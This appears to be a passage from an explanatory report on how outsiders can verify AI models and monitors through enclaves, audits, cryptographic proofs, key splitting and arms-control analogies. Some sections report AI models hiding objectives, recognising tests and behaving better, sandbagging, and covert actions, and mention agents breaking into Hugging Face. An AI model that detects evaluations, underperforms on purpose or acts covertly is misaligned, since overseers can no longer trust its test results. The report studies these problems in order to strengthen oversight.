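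These experiments show the pattern more reliably than the exact numbers. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs, and the researchers trained the probes on examples they had already labelled, which a real auditor often won't have. An auditor with a better method might also learn more from the same access. But even the weakest auditor in the study got an answer to each question, which is more than a regulator gets from one "pass" for a whole batch of conversations.

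### Hidden objectives

In a 2025 experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked teams of people to investigate a language model that had a hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Goyal and colleagues summarise the result: teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send questions and receive answers through the model's API did not.

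This is closer to a real audit because the investigators had to work out what to look for, but it is limited evidence. With only a handful of teams, differences in skill or luck could matter. Access to weights is also different from access to training data. If the objective left clear traces in the training documents, for instance, a company could have helped the unsuccessful team a great deal by showing it those documents without sharing the weights.

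### Models that recognise tests

A tester who sees only results also has to assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some then behave better. A model may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes METR's warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

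Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives figures from an experiment with OpenAI on the same model, o3. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, counted how often o3 took covert actions, then edited the model's written reasoning. When the researchers removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

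If the pass mark were 15%, o3 would have passed with its own reasoning and failed once its thoughts about being tested were removed. Neither figure is the true rate in everyday use, and editing a model's reasoning could affect it in other ways. But the two changes had opposite effects, as expected if awareness of the test caused the difference. An outsider with ordinary customer access could not have run this experiment, because customers can't edit reasoning that a model has already written.

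Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, but measurements of its activations suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume this awareness is always present and affects any result based on outputs alone. This is more a precaution than a finding, since some tests measure abilities a model has no reason to hide.

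A monitor that reads real conversations has an advantage here, because the people it watches are not being tested. But the provider still has to test the monitor, and a monitor that recognised planted cases might judge them more carefully than genuine ones. Its test score would then overstate how well it judges genuine cases.

### What counts as appropriate access

European regulators have asked for better access without defining it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access that they believe match those terms.

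| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as probabilities or activations | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, white-box | See all internals and retrain the model for a test | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

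Knowing which tests the company ran and how its safeguards work matters as much as seeing inside the system, because it lets evaluators look for what the company missed. Time matters too. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas a long evaluation might last more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger and, by giving them more context, less likely to overstate one.

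Companies have reasons to resist showing outsiders more than results. Even the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal details of its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

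People who agree on the levels can still disagree about which one to require. In January, Charnock and colleagues matched the state of the art to AL2, while noting that standards may change. In May, Apollo Research wanted the minimum to include the ability to retrain a model, which belongs to AL3. It also wanted outside evaluators to get the same access as a company's own testers unless the company could show that they didn't need it. Unlike a fixed list, that rule raises the standard whenever the company improves its internal tests, but it would do little good at a company that tests badly.

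A pass or fail result gives an evaluator less than AL1, which at least lets them read the model's answers. But the levels describe what a person can see, and a program inside an enclave can access more than that. A test could read every activation there and release only a pass or fail. Such a test would be much harder for the model to fool, though the auditor would have to trust that the test's designer chose the right signal.

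### Frontier AI auditing

An auditor with access to only one model cannot see what else the company is doing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the whole company. AVERI, the institute that later tested Gemini in the double-blind evaluation, led the work. An auditor would verify the company's safety and security claims, and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. The auditor would examine evidence including model internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

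The proposal grades each audit from AI Assurance Level 1 to 4 by how much confidence it justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

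Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers start at level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, and that the most advanced aim for level 2 in the near term. They don't consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet. To rule out deception, auditors must establish that nothing important is happening out of their sight. Even a proposal that would give them far more access than an enclave leaves a full solution to this completeness problem for the future.

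Under this proposal, auditors would choose their own methods and widen their inquiry if they found reason to. METR could not do this at OpenAI, where an agreement fixed its questions in advance. A new model or a serious incident could trigger another review, and a finding would lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer held. Without such a rule, a company could display a pass for a monitor it had since replaced.

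The public might still receive little more than a verdict. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and would let companies publish a summary or an edited report while directors, executives and sometimes regulators read the full one. But somebody independent has still read the evidence and must explain the conclusion, which nobody does when a sealed monitor gives the auditor only a "pass" as well.

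That makes the quality of the auditors crucial. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and they want alternatives to letting companies pay their own auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises auditors of public companies. Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo and AVERI. This work gives them expertise, but they could also gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to want someone else to set the price and scope.

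### Proving that a rule was followed

An organisation can prove some of what an auditor wants to know without revealing how its system works. Kroll, Huey and colleagues described one approach in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), an article on holding automated decisions to legal standards. They wanted to give people evidence of procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation decided everyone's case by the same rule and chose that rule in advance.

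Suppose the drug company suspects that the provider judges it more harshly than its competitors. Before the monitoring starts, the provider publishes a commitment to its rule R:

c = hash(R, k)

The random number k prevents anyone from discovering R by hashing likely rules and comparing the results. After each decision, the provider gives the customer a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a rule R and a number k that match c, and that the verdict y follows from applying this rule to the customer's conversations x:

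y = R(x)

The customer can check the proof without learning R. If every customer checks against the same c, the provider can't quietly switch to a stricter rule for one of them. Customers also help check completeness, because each would notice if its own proof were missing.

The proof shows that the provider applied R consistently, but not that R is a good rule. It would be just as valid if R failed every conversation that mentioned a nerve agent, including those about antidote research. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues extended this kind of proof to trained models in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). A provider could also prove that its monitor gave the right answer on 95% of a committed set of test conversations. Somebody would then have to judge whether those conversations were realistic and whether 95% was good enough.

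Rowstron sees a difficulty in proving anything about qualitative questions, and using a language model as the monitor doesn't remove it. Whether a chemist is working on a weapon is a matter of judgement. A proof can show that the model calculated its "fail" correctly, because that calculation is exact, but the quality of the judgement still depends on the model.

The other obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models. They looked for a way to use methods for running models privately to detect companies that secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. A few months later, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presented a system for verifying a language model's work from end to end. If such proofs become practical enough, auditors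 will no longer have to trust a chipmaker to know that the agreed model ran, but they will still have to find out whether that model was a good choice.

### Letting internal signals out

To audit an AI system, outsiders need more than proofs and the system's answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also describes a gap between what engineers could build and what companies use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argued for tests that go beyond a model's answers. In 2026, Tlaie's team at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, worked on a way to run such tests.

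*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design. As in the double-blind evaluation, the model and the tests are brought together inside an enclave, but here the auditor's code can record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and track which specialised parts of the model handle each word. It can also calculate how small changes to the input would affect the result. The weights stay inside the enclave, and controls at the exit restrict and record its output.

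*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar architecture. A standard interface would let evaluators request specific signals without seeing the model's weights, and a governed channel would limit how much information they could take away. The paper concludes that the hardware is ready for production, but the evaluator interface still needs to be built and tested.

The probes for detecting lies show how little might have to come out. Goyal and colleagues compressed the activations at each depth into 256 numbers per reply. At 16 bits per number, that makes

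256 × 16 × 3,000 ≈ 12.3 million bits

for 3,000 replies, or about 1.5 megabytes. The 70 billion parameters of the Llama model they tested would take up about 90,000 times as much space at the same precision. If the probe also ran in the enclave, the auditor could take away just 3,000 scores. A small output is not automatically harmless, since an evaluator who chose the questions cleverly could learn something about the model's design from it, so someone would have to review the signals as well as count the bits.

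Pour Demain tried the method on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for Tinfoil, whose platform Pour Demain used, report extra time of 33% to 38%. They list 33.4% for GLM-5.1 in their detailed results, and the higher figure, 38.3%, seems to be for a second model that they don't name.

| How the second model ran | Outside the enclave | Inside | Extra time |
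|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One step at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One step at a time, recording internals | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The recording software causes most of the extra time. To produce each token, the main processor has to give the graphics processor hundreds of instructions. Normally it saves the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The recording software has to interrupt the model at each layer to copy its activations, so it turns this shortcut off. In an enclave, the processors encrypt what they send each other, and every additional message adds a delay.

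The percentages compare sealed tests with equally slow tests outside the enclave, which makes the method look cheaper than it is. Compared with running the second model normally outside the enclave, recording its internals inside took almost five times as long:

2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9

OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), which announces a November event where Tlaie was to propose a European pilot, reports an overhead of only 5% to 7% for a model of the same size. That fits the 6.7% that McCann-Sayles and Verma report for GLM-5.1 running normally, so the figure probably covers reading the model's answers but not looking inside it. Engineers could reduce the higher figure by turning off the shortcut only for the layers they want to record. Even at five times the normal cost, a test of a few thousand questions would be a small expense for a company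 that trains such models.

The test would cover only the weights the lab chose to load. Customers could use a hash to confirm that these weights were answering their questions, but not to learn about a more capable model the lab used internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model OpenAI had not released. An auditor who had spent the summer testing OpenAI's public models in an enclave, with access to every activation, would have had no reason to know this one existed.

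## What happens when states must act on a pass or a fail?

A regulator that doubts a pass can order a company to hand over its records, but nobody can give that order to a rival state. If two governments agreed to limit their AI development, each would have to rely partly on results whose underlying evidence it couldn't examine when deciding whether to stay in the agreement. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and engineers have built them detectors that show only a green or a red light.

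### A detector that shows only a light

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked together on the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, they wanted a system that would let the two states place material from nuclear weapons under permanent international monitoring while it was still in secret forms. The IAEA had to be able to draw credible, independent conclusions, but the two states had to make sure it learned nothing about how to design or make a weapon, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

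Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the instrument that the three sides planned. Plutonium gives off gamma rays, which indicate the isotopes present, and neutrons, which help to show how much plutonium there is. Detectors measure both while the object stays in its container, and a simple computer answers three questions:

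- Is there any plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?
- Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum?

A low ratio points to weapons-grade plutonium, which VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* defines as at least 93% plutonium-239. The parties had not yet agreed on the minimum mass in 2001.

The inspector receives only yes-or-no answers. Engineers call the protection around the detector an information barrier. Shielded cabinets block radio signals, and data can cross the barrier in only one direction. The computers have no hard drives, and their working memory clears when the power goes off. If anyone tries to get in during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

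### Is the light honest?

The host needs to be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspector that its pass-or-fail light shows the true result. These demands conflict, because almost anything that helps the inspector examine the machine could also let secrets out. Inspectors normally calibrate a detector on samples from the stockpile they are checking, after measuring those samples independently. Doing this with warhead material would reveal the secrets, so they have to use unclassified plutonium, which may be quite different from the plutonium in the warheads.

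The designers therefore gave the instrument an open mode, which shows the inspector all the data from an unclassified sample, and a secure mode, which shows only the answers. The security circuits don't communicate with the measuring equipment, so the equipment can't detect which mode it is in and behave differently. (Tests of AI models lack this safeguard when the models can recognise that they are being tested.) At a demonstration in 2000, a Russian delegation chose a sample that engineers had already measured in open mode, and the engineers measured it again in secure mode to show that the answers agreed.

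Even so, both American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Engineers could see diagnostic information only in open mode, so they spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggest showing error codes to the host alone, through a one-way link that would stop the host from tampering with the machine. That would make repairs easier, but the inspector would have to take the host's word for what had gone wrong. Unlike the engineers in this case, rival states would have reason to suspect each other of sabotage.

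Political changes in Washington and Moscow ended the initiative before inspectors could use the instrument on a stockpile.

### What Britain and Norway found

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a barrier that Norway and the United Kingdom began to develop together in 2007, the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Each country built a prototype from the same design. Hoibraten (2011) explains that the control unit shows a green light if fissile material is present and a red light if it is not. In an early exercise, radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium.

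The partners later tested the device on real plutonium, first at Dounreay in Scotland and then on standard samples of known composition. These tests let them estimate how often it would wrongly show green or red in a laboratory. They found it harder to decide what a light would mean for an object of unknown composition. A detector is more likely to be wrong about plutonium close to the threshold, but the barrier hides how close it is, so the inspector can't tell which error rate applies.

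In December 2010 Norway and Britain also rehearsed an inspection, in which Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania" visiting a weapons site in "Torland", played by Britain. The host withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. Fire and explosives rules cut the time the inspectors could spend inside. They could not identify routes by which someone might remove material, and they suspected that the host could fool the detector. They left without a workable inspection strategy. The barrier had not failed, but the inspectors knew too little about the container and the building around it for a green light to mean much.

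The United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a warhead in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily events could disrupt the participants' confidence in the process.

### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a different method in 2014. The inspector compares a warhead with an object they already accept as genuine, rather than measuring the warhead's properties. *ZKPs* (2020) outlines the procedure, which resembles laying a photographic negative over its print.

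The host secretly prepares two films, each already exposed with the negative of the warhead's X-ray-like image, and seals them in boxes. The inspector decides which film goes behind which object. Radiation passes through each object and adds a positive image to the negative. If the object matches the warhead, the two images cancel and the film comes out a flat grey. The inspector learns only that the objects match.

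A host with a fake warhead could prepare one film to match the fake. But the trick works only if the inspector happens to put that film behind the fake, which is an even chance. If they repeat the test ten times with fresh films, the host's chance of escaping falls to

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) develops the idea further. The system's great advantage is that no computer ever has to hold the secret image, so there is less electronic equipment to distrust. But if the images don't cancel, the film shows a partial picture of how the objects differ. An honest host whose warhead had shifted in its container could therefore fail the test and also reveal part of the design.

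### Checking a rival's AI workloads

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that checking an AI agreement would look a lot like arms control, except that a program could do the inspecting. States can examine a program in full and design it to erase what it reads, which they can't do with a human inspector. Harack thinks commercial enclaves are probably good enough for ordinary AI models but would not rely on them against a determined great power, so designs for states add further protection.

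*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes using two data centres. The inspected state runs its AI work in its own data centre, where the hardware publishes hashes of what it does. Later, the state takes the underlying records to a second data centre in a neutral country, which both sides have helped to build and continue to monitor. The hashes show that the records are genuine. The other state's tests then run on the records, and only the results leave the second data centre. Harack and colleagues believe that states could check rules on data-centre computing this way within a few years, if they made a serious effort.

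Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, keeps the evidence inside the inspected country. The design, a 2026 working draft from MIRI's technical governance team, would work as follows:

1. Simple devices on the network cables hash the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers. Both states store the hashes, but only the inspected state keeps the readable data.
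2. At any later date, the verifying state picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The inspected state feeds the matching data into an isolated room at its own site. The room contains at least three sets of computers: its own, the verifying state's and a third party's.
4. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the AI computation and looks for forbidden uses.
5. The computers compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.

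After a pass, the room might release only the hashes it checked. After a fail, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data, but the data would stay inside. Nobody has built the complete system, and it would miss a secret data centre because it can check only servers that have the devices attached.

### Three hundred checks

Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. As with rerunning a company's declared jobs, if 1% of a state's workloads break the rules and a check always catches a violation in the workload it examines, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This number hardly depends on how many workloads the state runs, so 300 checks would be enough for ten million workloads or ten billion.

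Now suppose each check also has a 0.1% chance of failing a workload that obeys the rules. This figure is only an assumption, since nobody can measure the error rate of a system that doesn't exist. The chance that a fully compliant state gets at least one fail is then

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

If the checks took place every month, the state would have only about a 3% chance of getting through a year without a fail.

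What should the other government believe after seeing one or more fails? Suppose it had thought there was a 10% chance that its rival was breaking the rules in 1% of workloads. A state that did so would get at least one fail 96% of the time, counting false alarms. The chance that the rival is cheating is now

(0.1 × 0.96) ÷ (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.26) ≈ 29%

The fail has nearly tripled the suspicion, but the rival is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

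The number of fails is much more informative.

| Fails in 300 checks | Chance if the state complies | Chance if 1% of workloads break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 26% | 96% |
| At least two | 3.7% | 84% |
| At least three | 0.4% | 64% |

A system that released a single verdict for the whole batch would hide this number. Releasing it would take only a little over eight bits and would let states tell a probable accident from a probable violation.

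Extra checks don't solve the problem if the cheating is rare enough. To catch violations in 0.1% of workloads with 95% probability, the verifying state needs about 3,000 checks. If checks also wrongly fail 0.1% of compliant workloads, a compliant state would have the same 95% chance of at least one fail. It would get three fails on average and a cheating state would get six, so any single batch of checks could easily mislead.

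### Explaining a fail

A state accused of cheating can blame a technical fault. Cankaya separates three cases. If the state can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the state may have lied about the workload or recorded a setting wrongly, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the outputs of the computers in the room don't match, no result comes out and the states have to investigate.

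Some excuses for a fail are more plausible than others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of device operation, or one every 3,800 years. A government that blamed cosmic rays for three fails in a month would be hard to believe. A mistake in the records is a more plausible excuse. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations affects the result, so an exact rerun needs a correct record of details such as how many requests the model processed together. A state could also reasonably argue that the software had misread a workload, because whether a workload served a forbidden purpose is partly a matter of judgement.

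The verifying state could also deliberately make the comparison fail by having its computer in the isolated room give a wrong answer. Whether a result appears would then carry one bit of secret information out of the room. Cankaya proposes that the two states agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate. A single disagreement could therefore be a violation, a breakdown or an attempt at spying, and each government would have a motive to favor the explanation that blamed the other.

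The accused may not know which test it failed. Harack points out that the verifying state, like other evaluators, may need to keep parts of its tests secret. The accused then can't argue that the test was a bad one.

The accuser has a different problem: it can't show anyone its evidence. In October 1962, the United States showed the United Nations photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. A government relying on a sealed check would have only a hash and the word "fail". The hash would identify the disputed record but not reveal its contents. If the third party's computers agreed, that would show the accuser had not invented the result. But allies asked to impose sanctions would still have to trust a test they had never seen.

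Cankaya warns that cheating becomes more attractive if states can dismiss fails as malfunctions, but that the agreement will collapse if they treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence.

### Repeating the check

Designers hope to remove many false alarms by repeating the calculation on different machines. If two sets of computers each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly failing a workload, and their errors were independent, both would fail the same compliant workload only once in a million checks. The chance of both failing a compliant workload at least once in 300 checks is about 0.03%, compared with 26% for one set alone. Cankaya wants the computers to come from separate suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that they don't share faults.

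Different hardware does not help when every machine has the same wrong information. If half of the false alarms came from badly kept records or an ambiguous rule, all the computers could make the same mistake. A compliant state's chance of at least one confirmed fail would then be

1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 14%

Repeat checks can therefore rule out a broken machine much more convincingly than a misunderstanding.

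### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

Cankaya's other reply is that the system doesn't have to stop every violation. A state that breaks an agreement in secret usually wants to keep the benefits of membership, so it has a lot to lose if others find out. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. Cheating does not pay if

d × C > G

where d is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is what the state expects to gain. An open attacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert one has to stay hidden every time. This makes random checks a strong deterrent even if each one covers only a tiny part of the state's activity.

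The argument assumes that detection leads to a penalty. If a state could avoid the penalty for three out of four fails by explaining them away, the expected penalty for cheating would drop to a quarter of what the formula gives. To restore it, states would need a way to find out what caused a fail, rather than better sensors, and other governments would have to accept the answer.

Baker and colleagues would support the technical checks with other kinds of evidence. They describe six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a fault in one should not affect the others. A software bug might be a believable explanation for a failed workload check, but not if the site had also used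 more power than it declared and an engineer had reported a secret project. The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. Much of the technology for the other layers still has to be built and tested against attack.

### Agreeing on the next step

Cankaya says that the states need an agreed procedure that ends by attributing a fail to either error or malice, but leaves the details open because they are partly political. Baker and colleagues list some possible responses, from mildest to most severe:

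- Ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control.
- Investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking a larger sample of its workloads.
- Allow more intrusive checks that release more information or let people read the records.
- Demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation.
- Impose part of a penalty, or threaten to.

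A government should consider the false alarm rate when choosing where on this list to begin. If every batch with a fail led to a shutdown, a compliant state checked monthly would have to close its data centres about three times a year. Requesting clarification and a second sample would be far less disruptive. A second sample of 300 with no fails would be strong evidence against violations in 1% of workloads, unless the state had stopped cheating after the first fail. The second sample should therefore come from records the state committed to before it knew it was under suspicion.

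More intrusive checks raise the risk to secrets again. Baker and colleagues note that even a few kilobytes, though far too little to contain a large model, could reveal an algorithm or some of a user's data. A state might refuse these checks because it was cheating or because it was protecting a military system, and outsiders could not tell which from the refusal.

Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors when automated tests can't settle a dispute. The assessors would read selected records in the neutral data centre and send out one bit for each judgement, possibly by raising a flag that both sides could see from a distance. They would remember what they read, so in the most sensitive cases they might have to live in isolation for years afterwards. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations but perhaps worth keeping as an option for a dispute that could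 destroy an important agreement. An assessor's judgement would be much harder to dismiss as a malfunction than an automated result, but the accusing government would still have only one bit to show its allies.

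## Who could open the sealed records, and on what conditions?

An accused state, a suspended customer and an incident investigator would all benefit if someone they trusted could read the disputed record. With a sealed log, the enclave still releases only "pass" or "fail" in everyday oversight, but an agreed group of people can open a record for an appeal, an incident or an audit. How well this works depends largely on who is in the group.

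### Sealing a record and dividing its key

In the drug company's case, the enclave would put each day's conversations into one record, together with the monitor's version, instructions and reasoning. It would then do three things:

1. Encrypt the record with a fresh key, so that opening one day's record doesn't open any other.
2. Publish a hash of the encrypted record in a log that people can add to but not edit, so that later changes show.
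3. Split the key into shares, send one to each holder and erase the key.

The customer can co-sign the history as well. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chatbot transcripts, combines the hashes of all conversations in an account into a single hash, which the user and the server both sign. Neither can later produce a different history with the other's signature on it.

The usual way to split a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two don't. The enclave hides the key in the formula for a parabola and gives each holder one point on it. Suppose the key is 7 and the enclave picks the other two coefficients, 5 and 1, at random. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17:

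f(x) = 7 + 5x + x²  (mod 17)

| Holder | x | Share f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | 13 |
| Customer | 2 | 4 |
| Regulator | 3 | 14 |
| Court | 4 | 9 |
| Independent auditor | 5 | 6 |

The provider, the customer and the regulator can recover the key from their shares:

3 × 13 − 3 × 4 + 14 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7

Without the regulator's share, the other two know only that the key is 10 plus that share. The share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different key, so they have learned nothing about the key. A real system would replace 17 with a prime number of about 77 digits.

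### Any three of five

Ten different groups of three could open a record.

| Group | Number of groups | When it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, customer and one outsider | 3 | Both sides want to settle a dispute |
| Customer and two outsiders | 3 | The customer appeals and the provider objects |
| Provider and two outsiders | 3 | The customer is a suspect and objects |
| Regulator, court and auditor | 1 | Both the provider and the customer object |

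Blocking an opening also takes three holders. If an incident embarrassed both the provider and the drug company, they would need help from one of the outsiders to keep the record sealed.

A higher threshold makes collusion harder, but it also makes an opening easier to block and accidental loss of the record more likely. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share while the record exists, and a separate 5% chance of having it stolen.

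| Shares needed | Refusals that block | Chance of losing the record | Chance that a thief can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |

These figures assume that the holders are independent, and that assumption is the weakest part of the scheme. If one government can direct the regulator, pressure the court and withdraw the auditor's licence, it effectively controls three shares and can open all the records. A provider that pays the auditor may need only one more ally to do the same.

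The parties could give the court a veto by splitting the key into two halves, both needed to open the record. The court would hold one half, and any two of the other four holders could rebuild the second. But the veto would only be worth having if the court were independent, and if the court lost its half, nobody could open the record again.

Shares also limit who can open a record, but not the reasons for opening it. Three holders could meet in private, combine their shares and read the drug company's conversations without leaving any trace.

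### Keys bound to one program and one chip

No person holds the private key to ZDR-lite, the encrypted store that lets a monitor look for patterns across conversations. The key is sealed to one program on one chip. *Data-Sealing*, from the documentation for the Keystone enclave system, explains how such a key survives a restart. The hardware derives the key from the identities of the processor, the enclave and the security monitor, which is the low-level software that isolates the enclave. The key stays the same as long as those three identities do, and changing any of them produces a different key.

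This prevents the secret meeting, because however many people collude, they can get only what the signed program releases. But the evidence now depends on that program and that chip.

If the provider fixes a bug in the monitor, the new version has a different identity and can't derive the key to the old records. The provider must either keep the faulty version to open those records or have it re-encrypt them for the new version before retiring it. Re-encryption could expose the records, because whoever approves new versions could approve one that prints out every conversation. The drug company would therefore want to check and sign each update.

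If the chip holding the key fails, the key is lost and the stored records become unreadable. Keeping the key in an outside service, such as the one Amazon offers for its enclaves, avoids this, but Trail of Bits warns in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) that it brings new threats, even when the same company runs both the enclave and the key service. An attacker can target the channel between the two, and some operational risks remain even if the cryptography is correct.

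Another solution is to copy the keys to several enclaves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CORDE, that does this. A separate ledger, which ran on three machines in their tests, holds the keys to saved conversations and releases them only to enclaves running the verified program. The ledger can survive the loss of one machine, but if too many fail, CORDE can't recover the keys. The underlying software supports recovery with shares of a key, but CORDE doesn't rely on this.

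*One party refuses to sign.* Suppose police arrest one of the company's chemists and want to know whether a colleague helped. If the existing plan doesn't allow that question, answering it requires a new plan, which the company must sign. The records are intact and the enclave could read them, but the company can keep them closed by not signing. A judge could fine the company for refusing but could not produce its signature.

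The first plan could prevent this deadlock by giving the five holders votes instead of key shares and letting any three approve a further question. The enclave would count their signatures, log the decision and open only the record they named. One stubborn party couldn't block an opening, as with the divided key, and no one could open records in secret, as with the chip-bound key. The plan still needs a backup in case the chips fail, and if that backup is a set of key shares, the holders could again meet and open records in secret.

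These problems remain open in commercial systems too. In a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for such designs.

### Sealed surveillance orders

American courts already have a system of sealed records that the public can't check. A federal judge can order a technology company to give investigators a user's data, seal the order and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts, and the public knows these figures only because Google chose to publish them.

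Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such orders, identified several problems with them. Courts forget to unseal orders after the seals expire. People can't appeal against surveillance they don't know about, while companies and investigators seldom have a reason to. Neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance there is. Smith proposed attaching a public cover sheet to each order, with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

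Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic version. Judges, investigators and companies all post to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, along with the date its seal expires.
2. The investigators send the company a request for data. They post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
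3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. After the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the commitment.

A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had allegedly forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, a forged order would have no judge's commitment behind it, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, investigators can prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without identifying which.

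The courts can also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. A judge who has issued 14 orders sends a random-looking number to each of twelve appeals courts, chosen so that the twelve numbers add up to 14. Each court adds the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the twelve sums add up to the national total. An attacker would have to compromise all twelve courts to learn any judge's figure. With more computation, the courts can also count how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google's data.

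| Task | Measured performance |
|---|---|
| Total for 1,000 judges, through twelve courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Total for 300 judges who all compute it together | Nearly 8 minutes |
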